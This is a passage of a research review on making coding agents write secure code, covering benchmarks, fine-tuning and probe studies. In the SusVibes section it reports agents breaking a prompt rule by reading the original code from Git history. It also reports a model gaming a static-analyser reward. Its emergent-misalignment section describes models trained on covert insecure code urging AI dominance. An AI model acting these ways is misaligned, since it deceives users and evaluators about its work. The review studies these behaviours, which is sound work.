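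In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with newer agents. They made 20 pairs of tasks from known memory flaws in five C and C++ projects. In each pair, the job and project were the same, but similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly safe in one version and mostly unsafe in the other. Five agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each version five times.

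Every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was unsafe. The rate of secure programs fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average drop of 35.4. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. In one example, the agent read a neighbouring file that did similar work and included a bounds check only when that file had one.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues also tested the effect of code that the agent had no need to use. In 96 tasks, they asked for a new web application in a repository that already held several unrelated ones. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the secure-pass rate by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications whose flaws couldn't occur in the new one had no consistent effect, so the agents were copying particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

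Instructions changed how much the agents copied from the surrounding code but didn't stop the copying. In the C and C++ tasks, agents wrote secure code more often when the surrounding code was safe, and telling them to follow the project's style widened that gap to between 39 and 55 percentage points. Warning them not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the surrounding code was safe, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

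Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. Three of the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own vulnerable code. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar unsafe code in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may not be the real cause, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which only the surrounding code had changed.

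This is partly encouraging for security fine-tuning, because these agents seem to have the same gap between knowing how to write secure code and doing it that SecPI narrowed in QwQ 32B. But developers usually want an agent to follow a project's conventions, so the agent has to recognise when a convention is unsafe and depart from it. The short problems in SecPI's data contain no project conventions.

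SVEN offers the only direct hint about how a tuned model would behave. With its secure prefix, the security rate on SQL injection stayed at 100% even when the prompt included an insecure neighbouring function. But the test included only one such function, in the same prompt, and SQL injection was SVEN's best-covered weakness.

The effect in real projects is also uncertain. The C and C++ test covers only 20 pairs, chosen because the project contained similar code, which the researchers edited to create the safe and unsafe versions. They counted a program as correct if the project built successfully, so some programs counted as correct in either group may not have worked as intended.

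### An analogy from general coding

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) measured whether general coding gains carry over from one kind of task to another within a single codebase. They used the code of Django, a large Python framework for building websites, to make three tasks: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one. They then trained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on each task separately, which gave six tuned models.

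All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other two Django tasks and LiveCodeBench, 13 of the 18 scores fell and the other five rose by at most 5 points. The 32-billion-parameter model trained to finish methods gained 14.5 points on that task but lost 22.8 at repairing methods.

Shibaev and colleagues also tested seven public models that other developers had trained to fix reported problems in real projects. This training had raised the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of such problems, by 13 to 33 points. Nearly half of the benchmark's problems come from Django, yet 18 of the models' 28 scores on the three Django tasks and LiveCodeBench fell. Six of the ten gains were in writing methods from descriptions, which suggests a little transfer to that task, but the largest of the six was 4.7 points, or about 17 of the 359 test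 methods.

If a model can gain so much on one task and so little on another in the same codebase, we have less reason to expect secure habits learned on isolated functions to carry over to repository work. The analogy is loose. The study covers one repository and models of up to 32 billion parameters, with one attempt per task and no agent tools. Some of the largest losses came from models that no longer followed the requested output format, so those losses do not necessarily show that the models lost coding ability.

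In addition, the public models had trained on repository work and were tested on single methods, whereas security fine-tuning would have to carry over in the opposite direction, from single functions to repository work. More importantly, Shibaev and colleagues measured coding skill, not security, and a habit of using existing knowledge could carry over more easily than a new skill.

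## Training coding agents on repository tasks: SecureVibe and AuraForge

Two projects from late 2026, SecureVibe and AuraForge, train coding agents on repository tasks from the start, rather than relying on security training to carry over from short functions. SecureVibe's agents also improved on weakness types whose CWE numbers were absent from the training data, although the largest gain in secure code was nine tasks out of 78. AuraForge offers more training tasks from real repositories and fairer security tests, but reports no result for untrained types.

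### SusVibes: feature requests with an unstated security requirement

Both projects test on SusVibes, a benchmark that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. Each task comes from a commit that fixed a vulnerability in a Python project. The team took the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature and write a request to implement it, without mentioning the flaw. One task is to write the method that clones a repository in GitPython, a library for working with Git. The code passes the security tests only if it calls `check_unsafe_options`, which the request doesn't mention.

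The projects' own developers wrote the tests. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old, vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, the fixed version passed both, and the version without the feature failed both. The reference solutions average 172 lines, in projects that average 162,000 lines.

In the first version, with 200 tasks, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 61% of the tasks and working, secure code for 10.5%. Zhao and colleagues later cut the set to 186 tasks, and the 2026 edition of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports 57% and 11.8% for the same agent. Telling agents which weakness to avoid made their code more secure but lowered the share of tasks with working code by about seven percentage points, so the share with working, secure code didn't improve.

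### What separates secure agents from insecure ones

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) began by comparing GPT 5.6 Sol with the open model Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes. On tasks where both wrote working code, Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the security risk behind the request.

They also labelled the security activity in 166 of GPT 5.6 Sol's working solutions. Activity aimed at the flaw in question correlated with secure code, at 0.47 for writing a protection, 0.29 for planning and 0.20 for testing. When they counted security activity of any kind, the correlations were negative, at −0.12 for protections and −0.19 for tests. These figures suggest that a general habit of care is less useful in a repository if the agent can't work out where the danger lies. They don't show that untargeted care does harm, because harder tasks may prompt more security testing.

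### SecureVibe's supervised stage

SecureVibe trains Qwen 3.5 35B on two sets of tasks. PatchEval-Gen has 200 feature requests in JavaScript, Python and Go. Wang, Peng and colleagues made it with the SusVibes procedure, after removing every vulnerability that also appears in SusVibes. AutoBaxBench has 560 web backends in the format of BaxBench, the backend benchmark used to test SecPI, but covers different applications. Each training set has the same form as one of the test sets.

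For the supervised stage, a larger open model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted 240 of these tasks 20 times each. The team kept only the successful attempts, 1,648 examples of four kinds:

- 505 ordinary feature requests with working, secure solutions;
- 938 requests that also name the weakness to avoid, again with working, secure solutions;
- 95 exercises in picking out the weaknesses that a request could lead to;
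- 110 exercises in writing a test that the vulnerable version fails and the fixed version passes.

To check whether the planning and testing exercises matter, they trained a second model on a similar number of examples without these exercises. Both models then attempted the tasks left out of the supervised stage.

| Secure-pass rate | 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks | 420 AutoBaxBench tasks |
|---|---|---|
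| Untrained Qwen 3.5 35B | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Coding examples only | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| All four kinds of example | 12.7% | 32.2% |

The exercises helped on backends. The supervised stage did not improve security on feature requests in real projects, even though these tasks came from the same collection as the training examples. The share of working programs on those tasks rose from 58.3% to 62.0%.

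### Reinforcement learning or hints

In the second stage, Qwen learns from its own attempts at the remaining 520 tasks. Wang, Peng and colleagues tried two variants, both starting from the supervised model.

The reinforcement-learning variant runs the functional and security tests on each attempt. An attempt that passes both earns a reward of 1, and one that works but is vulnerable earns 0.5. An attempt that fails the functional tests gets −0.5, and the penalty is larger if the agent submits no usable change. The optimiser then compares the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of several attempts at the same task:

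$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose two of four attempts work but are vulnerable, and the other two don't work. The mean reward is 0, so the vulnerable attempts have an $\hat{A}_i$ of +1, and training pushes the model towards working, vulnerable code because none of the attempts was better. If all four attempts work but are vulnerable, their rewards are equal and the procedure skips the task. Security therefore improves only on tasks that the model sometimes solves securely by itself.

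The hint-guided variant is designed for tasks where that rarely happens. It uses two copies of the same model. The student sees the plain request $x$ and writes a solution $\hat{y}$. The teacher reads the same solution token by token, but its prompt $\tilde{x}$ also contains hints about the vulnerability. Training reduces the difference between their predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

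Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the model's prediction for the next token, $D$ measures how far apart two predictions are, and only the student's side changes. The student gets a signal at every token, even on tasks it never solves. As with SecPI, the model learns to act as if it had advice that its prompt no longer contains. According to the paper's appendix, this variant also keeps the test rewards, so the two variants differ mainly in whether they use hints.

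GPT 5.6 Sol wrote the hints from the vulnerability records and the hidden security tests. The shortest hints, which only name the type of weakness, barely improved security. The most detailed hints, which include inputs that trigger the flaw, helped much more, so the team used those. In SecPI's tests on short functions, by contrast, naming the weakness was the most effective prompt for the untrained QwQ 32B. Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the agent's difficulty is in turning the type of weakness into a concrete threat to the code it is writing, not in knowing the type.

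### Results on SusVibes and BaxBench

All three trained models beat the untrained one on both benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the share of working programs rose by 13.6 points on SusVibes and by 8.2 points on BaxBench (from 32.9% to 41.1%). The secure-pass rate on BaxBench rose by 6.9 points. The hint-guided model did best on security in SusVibes, and its secure-pass rate rose by an average of 4.8 points across the two benchmarks. Training also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test security, from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%.

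On SusVibes, the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that are also secure is also smaller for the trained models than for GPT 5.6 Sol. Wang, Peng and colleagues count this as a success, but the gap shrinks too when a model writes fewer working programs, and a model that wrote none would have no gap.

The paper also reports gains for the second-stage models on 100 "held-out" PatchEval-Gen tasks and 420 from AutoBaxBench. The appendix lists the same numbers of tasks for second-stage training, so these models may have been tested on tasks they trained on. The results on SusVibes and BaxBench don't have this problem.

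### Weakness types absent from training

Wang, Peng and colleagues call a weakness type unseen if its exact CWE number appears in neither training set. SusVibes has 48 unseen types, spread over 78 tasks. In 71 of these tasks every listed type is unseen, and the other seven also involve a type seen in training. BaxBench has three unseen types, spread over 140 tasks: CWE-117 (unsafe log entries), CWE-400 (letting a user exhaust the server's resources) and CWE-434 (accepting dangerous file uploads).

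The table gives the published rates, with the number of tasks in brackets. The secure share is the second number divided by the first.

| Tasks with unseen types | Programs that work | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SusVibes (78 tasks)** | | | |
| Untrained Qwen 3.5 35B | 20.5% (16) | 7.7% (6) | 38% |
| Supervised stage only | 30.8% (24) | 12.8% (10) | 42% |
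| With reinforcement learning | 33.3% (26) | 15.4% (12) | 46% |
| With hints | 38.5% (30) | 19.2% (15) | 50% |
| **BaxBench (140 tasks)** | | | |
| Untrained Qwen 3.5 35B | 31.4% (44) | 10.7% (15) | 34% |
| Supervised stage only | 33.6% (47) | 13.6% (19) | 40% |
| With reinforcement learning | 39.3% (55) | 17.9% (25) | 45% |
| With hints | 40.0% (56) | 13.6% (19) | 34% |

The hint-guided model carried over best to feature requests in existing projects, and the reinforcement-learning model to backends written from scratch. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to how often the agent succeeds in training. About 30% of its attempts on AutoBaxBench were both working and secure, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen, so reinforcement learning had more successful attempts to learn from on backends.

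Much of the security gain comes from writing more working code. On SusVibes, the hint-guided model solved nine more tasks securely than the untrained model. If the share of its working programs that were secure had stayed at 38%, the extra working programs alone would have accounted for about five of those nine. On BaxBench, the same calculation accounts for about four of the ten extra tasks solved securely with reinforcement learning, and for the whole gain with hints.

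### How new the unseen types are

Matching exact CWE numbers is a weak test of whether a weakness type is new, for the same reasons as with SVEN. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the hint-guided model's better results on file uploads (CWE-434) to their similarity to path traversal (CWE-22), a trained type with especially detailed hints. They also mention that reinforcement learning had no successful attempts at CWE-434 during training, which is odd if the training tasks contained no such weakness.

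The applications in the BaxBench test typically involve several weakness types at once, so a backend with an unseen type can become secure because the agent got better at a trained type, such as SQL injection. The 140 tasks are also probably ten applications, each repeated in 14 frameworks, which makes them less varied than 140 separate applications would be.

Resource exhaustion may be the most informative family because, by the paper's own grouping, it is the only one of the 11 with no tasks in either training set. SusVibes has 23 such tasks and BaxBench has 112. Separate scores for the 23 SusVibes tasks would give a cleaner test of transfer to a new family, though a small one.

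### Whether 78 tasks can carry the claim

Wang, Peng and colleagues report that the hint-guided model's security gain on the 78 tasks is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0117. That is exactly what a standard paired test gives if ten tasks went from failure to success and one went the other way. If training had no effect, each of the 11 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

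$$p = \frac{2\,(1 + 11)}{2^{11}} = 0.0117$$

The gain is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is uncertain. On the same assumption, the 95% interval is about 4 to 19 points. The hint-guided model was the best of three trained models, and multiplying the p-value by three to allow for that gives 0.035, still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper reports no significant security result for reinforcement learning on these tasks, and no p-values for BaxBench.

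These tests compare overall secure-pass rates, so they don't show that the agents became more careful about unseen weaknesses. That claim depends on the share of working programs that were secure, which rose from 6 of 16 to 15 of 30. These samples are too small to tell whether the increase is real or due to chance.

The hint-guided model gained 11.5 points on the 78 SusVibes tasks with unseen weakness types, but its gain over all 186 tasks must be below 10 points, because it improved on both benchmarks and gained 4.8 points on average over the two. Training on a weakness should help at least as much as not training on it, so either the 78 tasks were favourable or most of what the agents learned had little to do with particular weaknesses. The gain on SWE-bench Verified suggests that they partly learned to work better in repositories.

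As with the earlier methods, a control would help. Wang, Peng and colleagues could train Qwen on the same repository tasks with only functional rewards and no security examples, then score it on the 78 tasks. They did train one model only on working, secure solutions, but that training still included security examples.

SusVibes scores are also less reliable because agents can look up the original code. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, audited 5,174 SusVibes runs by 26 combinations of agent and model. The prompt forbade these lookups, but agents made them in 16% of the runs, and in up to 40% for one model. Most read the code from the project's Git history. Wang, Peng and colleagues noticed agents searching online for the original patches and forbade online retrieval through Git in their tests, but such a rule doesn't block access to the history stored with the project. An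 agent that copies the old, vulnerable version passes the functional tests and fails the security tests, so these lookups could inflate the functional gains more than the security gains.

### AuraForge: tests written from the attacker's side

The SusVibes procedure can only use fixes that come with a security test, and many have none. Existing tests often check for the developers' particular repair, so a program that blocks the attack in a different way can fail. A model trained on such tests learns to avoid good solutions. In October 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues developed AuraForge, which has agents write the tests instead. Lei Li and Danqing Wang worked on SusVibes, SecureVibe and AuraForge.

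AuraForge builds a security test in three steps:

1. An agent reads the public records of a vulnerability without seeing the project. It writes down what an attacker must never be able to achieve, where the attacker can get in, which different attacks are possible, and which differences between correct programs the tests should ignore.
2. A second agent works inside the vulnerable version of the project and writes tests for each attack. The tests check only the effect of the attack. For a cross-site scripting flaw, a test might check that the page contains no script that a browser would run, without requiring any particular escaped text. The agent can apply the real fix temporarily to check that its tests can tell the two versions apart.
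3. The procedure runs the tests on fresh copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions, outside the agent's control. It accepts them only if both runs finish without errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one.

AuraForge also deletes the project's Git history and any leftover copies of the original code, and blocks commands that would download them. The resulting training set, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 repositories and covers 177 CWEs. Of these tasks, 476 are in Python and the rest are in TypeScript or JavaScript. They average 8.6 security tests, about three times the average in the part of the collection with human-written tests.

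Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on 2,450 working programs that agents had written for 347 tasks. The tests agreed on 93% of the programs, and the team treated those results as correct. For the rest, the team had a language model attack each program to determine which result was right, and checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

| | Vulnerable programs rejected | Secure programs wrongly rejected |
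|---|---|---|
| Human-written tests | 98.3% | 16.7% |
| AuraForge tests | 98.6% | 2.8% |

The detection rates are probably too high, since a vulnerable program that passes both kinds of test counts as secure. The difference in false rejections is more convincing. Of the 183 tasks with at least one secure program, the human-written tests rejected every secure program on 33, and AuraForge's tests did so on four. SusVibes relies on human-written tests, and such tests rejected 12.8% of the secure Python programs in this comparison, so the published secure-pass rates on SusVibes are probably somewhat low for every model.

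### What AuraForge's training data achieved

Wang, Zhao and colleagues used the tests to choose training examples. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the AuraGym tasks, sometimes with hints about the vulnerability, and the team kept 594 attempts that worked and were secure. They removed the hints from the prompts and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these attempts. For comparison, they trained the same model on attempts chosen with human-written tests.

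They tested on SusVibes and on a new set of 82 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks. The new set shares no repositories with the training data, and 69 of its tasks come from vulnerabilities fixed in 2026, which makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers.

| | SusVibes: working | SusVibes: working and secure | New set: working | New set: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
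| Trained with human-written tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with AuraForge tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, untrained | 84.4% | 21.5% | 92.7% | 18.3% |

Averaged over the two test sets, training with AuraForge's tests raised the share of working programs by 19.7 points and the secure-pass rate by 6.2 points, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 points for human-written tests. AuraForge presents this as evidence that its tests give better supervision, and better tests may well have helped. But the security advantage is only two tasks on each test set, with 11 secure passes instead of 9 on SusVibes and 7 instead of 5 on the new set. The model trained with AuraForge's tests also had more tasks to learn from, because only 431 tasks have human-written tests.

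None of these experiments tests transfer to untrained weakness types or languages. The training data and test sets use the same three languages, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the new test set to include every weakness label in the pool of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, without trying to exclude types that the model had trained on. Some labels may occur only in the test repositories, but the researchers give no separate score for those. The results do show that training on some repositories improves work in others, which the earlier studies of short functions could not show.

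### Why function rises more than security

In both projects, the trained agents improved much more at writing working code than at writing secure code. Part of the difference arises because only working programs can count towards the secure-pass rate. On SusVibes, training with AuraForge's tests raised the number of working programs from Qwen3.5-4B from 24 to 52, and the number of those that were also secure from four to 11. If the share of working programs that were secure had stayed the same, the extra working programs would have accounted for about five of the seven additional secure ones.

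The request also helps the agent make the feature work, but not make it secure. It describes what the feature should do, and the agent can run the code to check. The agent has to discover the security requirement for itself, and it never sees the security tests. The examples in AuraGym come from a stronger model that solved real tasks, so every example also teaches ordinary skills, such as finding the right file and checking a change. Each task involves perhaps one or two weaknesses, so far fewer examples teach the agent about any particular weakness.

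SecureVibe's rewards add to the imbalance. An agent gains a full point for going from broken code to working but vulnerable code, and only another half point for making that code secure. A larger reward for security might change the balance, but it would not help on tasks where no attempt is secure. The detailed hints do help on those tasks, which may explain why the hint-guided model had the larger security gain on SusVibes.

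Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave the use of their tests as rewards to future work. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, on other coding tasks, running attacks makes a better reward than scanning code. The study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 655 tasks, rewarding programs for passing their unit tests and for withstanding a fixed set of attack scripts. On 164 new tasks, the model had a secure-pass rate of 68.7%, compared with 57.1% when a static analyser supplied the security reward. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score on new tasks eventually fell while the static analyser's reward was still rising, so the model was learning to satisfy the analyser. The new tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks, and the study did not test the trained models on weakness types absent from training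 or on repositories.

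## What the results suggest about targeted safety training

How well training on a narrow set of security examples carries over depends on whether a model lacks the knowledge to write safe code or has it and doesn't use it. SecPI reports gains from training on problems with no security content, which suggests that the model already had knowledge it wasn't using, but those gains come from one model.

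### Security signals inside the models

Researchers can look for information that a model encodes but doesn't use by training a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that turns a vector $h$ from one of the model's layers into a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$. Researchers choose $w$ and $b$ using labelled programs so that vulnerable ones score higher. The probe is too simple to analyse code itself, so if it scores new kinds of program correctly, the model has probably already computed something relevant.

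In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) fitted such probes to five open models. The training data were SVEN's Python pairs for path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. The test used 234 published vulnerabilities in Python projects, none labelled with any of those four types. The probe scored the code before and after the developers' fix. Depending on the model, it gave the vulnerable version the higher score in 62% to 69% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. In the 147 cases where the fix changed a single function, which allow a cleaner comparison, the range was 61% to 67%.

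The same models did worse when asked directly. They gave the same written verdict on both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. Wiryadi also compared the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no", which can differ between two programs even when the written answer doesn't. After the model had reasoned step by step, this measure picked out the vulnerable version 45% to 58% of the time. The probe did better on all five models, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

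The signal is therefore real but modest, and some of the test types may not be truly new, because excluding four CWE numbers still leaves close relatives, such as other forms of injection. In preliminary runs, the probe did no better than chance on weakness types found mainly in C and C++.

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found a stronger signal in C, along with a clear limit to it. They studied eight open models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. For each layer, they subtracted the average vector of the secure functions, $\bar{s}$, from that of the vulnerable ones, $\bar{v}$, which gives a direction:

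$$\hat{d} = \frac{\bar{v} - \bar{s}}{\lVert \bar{v} - \bar{s} \rVert}$$

For a new pair with vectors $v_i$ and $s_i$, the direction $\hat{d}$ orders the two versions correctly if $(v_i - s_i) \cdot \hat{d} > 0$. This happened in 87% to 88% of pairs across most layers. But when a probe scored programs one at a time, its best AUROC was only 0.648. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing gives 0.5.

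Both results can hold at once. Suppose fixing one program lowers its score from 9.1 to 9.0, and fixing another lowers its score from 2.1 to 2.0. The direction scores each vulnerable version above its repaired version, but no single cut-off separates vulnerable programs from secure ones, because the first program still scores far higher after its fix than the second did before its fix.

The direction also carried over between weakness families. When Melo and colleagues computed it from buffer overflows alone, it correctly ordered 84% of pairs involving information leaks and 80% of those involving resource leaks. Transfer to and from injection flaws was weaker, at 70% to 75%. The direction may reflect danger in general, or it may reflect whether code has been edited, since the vulnerable version in every pair is the one before a change. Melo and colleagues point out that ruling out the second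 explanation would take pairs of C programs with edits unrelated to security, which are scarce.

A signal that compares two versions could still help a model write code, because writing code means choosing between continuations, such as `strcpy` and `strncpy`. SafeCoder and TSP train models on such comparisons. But neither probe study tested whether models use the signal when they write code, and a probe can detect information that doesn't affect a model's output.

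### Supplying the knowledge as text

Another way to tell whether a model lacks security knowledge or just doesn't use it is to put security advice in the prompt and see what changes. *RESCUE* does this with a library that GPT-4o distilled from part of SafeCoder's training data. For each weakness type, the library has a guideline and shortened examples of fixes. The table gives the change in secure-pass rate on CodeGuard+, in percentage points, for weakness types that the library covers and for those it doesn't. The last row is the plain average.

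| | Types in the library (52 prompts) | Types missing from it (42 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +9.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +20.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +8.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +5.8 | +4.3 |
| Average | +8.7 | +3.9 |

Every model started lower on the prompts for missing types, so a ceiling effect does not explain the smaller gain there. Relevant knowledge helped more than twice as much as loosely related knowledge, which suggests that these models lacked some specific facts. The 3.9-point gain on missing types amounts to fewer than two of the 42 prompts. *RESCUE* offers three explanations for this gain: different weakness types share patterns, general guidelines apply widely, and advice about one flaw can prompt a model to use what it knows about another. A control with randomly chosen security advice would help separate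 these explanations, but the study has none.

Tests of coding agents show more clearly that models can have security knowledge without using it. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) showed agents the failing security tests for working but vulnerable code they had written and asked for a repair. The agents succeeded 85.7% of the time. In a new session, on other tasks with the same weakness type, they wrote the flaw again in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

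Keeping the repair in the conversation lowered the rate from 36.7% to 13.9% on a variant of the repaired problem. On a different problem with the same weakness type, the rate was 20.0%, no better than the 18.3% for agents without the repair. A worked example in the prompt therefore did not carry over even within one weakness type.

Guo and colleagues then gave agents written advice instead of an earlier repair. Much of the advice came from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers.

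| Advice in the prompt | Attempts with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 OWASP secure coding principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, rewritten for this class of code | 16.7% |
| Advice written for the particular task | 6.9% |

Only the advice in the last two rows measurably improved results compared with no advice. The rewritten principle contains the same knowledge as the published one, but it also names the situation where it applies and the check the code needs. The agents apparently had trouble recognising that a general rule applied to the code in front of them. SecureVibe reports a similar conclusion from its hints.

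PRECEPT automates the rewriting. An agent, whose weights stay fixed, attempts training tasks using a library of published principles. A separate copy of the same model diagnoses each failure and proposes a change to one or more principles. The procedure keeps a change only if it appears to help in new attempts without breaking too much working code.

In the main test, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure with the library, compared with 79.7% to 81.9% without it. The test tasks were new, but the training tasks covered all of their weakness types. Guo and colleagues ran one test in which the training and test tasks shared no CWE, using 73 CWEval tasks for training and 46 for testing. There, the revised library did about as well as the published principles it started from. This is only weak evidence against transfer, because the training tasks covered 18 weakness types,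 mostly with a single problem for each, repeated in five languages.

Agents can also apply the revised principles to tasks they don't suit. One principle, learned from tasks about exposing sensitive data, is to fill in text templates with Python's `format` function. Some command injection tasks use web templates with placeholders such as `{{name}}`, which `format` handles differently, so the agent produced "Hello, {Alice}!" instead of "Hello, Alice!". Agents that opened this principle failed their functional tests in 72% of attempts, compared with 33% for the others.

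The method did not help in real projects. On 48 SusVibes tasks, the secure-pass rate was 6.9% both without advice and with a library trained on other SusVibes projects. About half of the failures that Guo and colleagues examined required knowledge of how the particular project enforces security. The agents also made a median of 108 tool calls per task and rarely returned to the principles after they started editing.

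### Training that moves the bias

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model gives a particular answer without changing how well it judges. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested how well eight untuned and 15 fine-tuned models detect flaws in existing code, using the vulnerable and repaired code for 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities. The best score was 52.1%, from an untuned model, and guessing would score 50%.

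Llama 3.1 8B shows what the tuning did. The figures are for vulnerabilities from before 2025.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Vulnerable programs it flagged | Repaired programs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| Tuned on PrimeVul, a set of real vulnerabilities | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| Tuned on VDISC, another large set | 90.4% | 7.3% |

The two figures in each row add up to about 100%, as they would if the model's answers didn't depend on whether the code was vulnerable. One training set made the model call almost all code safe, the other made it call almost all code vulnerable, and neither made it better at distinguishing safe code from vulnerable code.

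Zibaeirad and Vieira also compared weakness types that the training labels covered with types they didn't. Qwen3-4B improved about equally on both, but mainly because it learned to answer questions, most of which the untuned model had declined, so its gains are not good evidence of transfer. The other two models got worse on both groups. When the task was to name the exact weakness, training on the five types in VDISC raised scores on those types by 27 to 33 points, while scores on other types stayed flat or fell slightly. That gain rests on 15 samples, so it amounts to four or five more correct answers.

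Flaws are especially hard to detect in the kernel, but the study still shows why equal gains on trained and untrained weakness types can mislead, because they may come from a change in general behaviour, such as answering more often.

### Emergent misalignment

A separate line of research found that the effects of narrow training on code spread much further than anyone in the security literature has reported. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant returns code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or the assistant's goals. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

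The tuned model sometimes said that AI should dominate humans, praised tyrants or gave dangerous advice. A judge model rated about 20% of its answers misaligned on eight selected questions and about 6% on a broader set chosen in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The effect was weaker in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with about 5% of answers rated misaligned on the selected questions.

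Two controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code from the same source did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the users' requests gave a harmless reason for wanting vulnerable code, such as a class on computer security. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the effect alone. The assistant's conduct also differed, since it secretly harms the user in the main experiment but does what the user asked in the educational version.

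Later work showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, at rates of up to 40%. It appeared even in models with as few as half a billion parameters. An extended version of Betley and colleagues' work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported a rate of about 50% for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

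The effect also seems easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers further trained the GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned, this time on secure code. About 120 examples brought its rate of misaligned answers back to roughly zero, and harmless examples from other subjects also worked. The researchers traced the misalignment partly to an internal feature associated with toxic characters in the model's training text. On that account, the insecure examples strengthened a character the model could already imitate, and a few good examples weakened it again. This doesn't show that 120 examples can teach secure coding, because the researchers measured the share of harmful answers to general questions, and the training restored behaviour the model had before.

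Changing the training prompts can also prevent unwanted behaviour from carrying over. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind the educational control by adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model then shows much less of that behaviour when the instruction is absent. SecPI does the reverse by removing an instruction that asks for the wanted behaviour. In both cases, whether the model carries a behaviour into new situations depends on whether the training prompt already asks for it.

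### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Training on insecure code changed how a model behaved in conversations about history and marriage, while SafeCoder's training on secure code barely changed the security rate on untrained weakness types. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Betley and colleagues counted answers that expressed harmful values or advice, and the security studies counted programs with particular flaws. A model can sound malicious without learning anything new, because its pretraining text contains many malicious characters. Writing secure code takes specific knowledge, which a change in the model's values doesn't supply.

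Training on secure code also has little room to reduce misaligned answers, because an ordinary assistant already gives almost none. Secure examples are consistent with the role the assistant learned in earlier training. Examples of hidden sabotage contradict that role, which can push training towards a more general change in the model.

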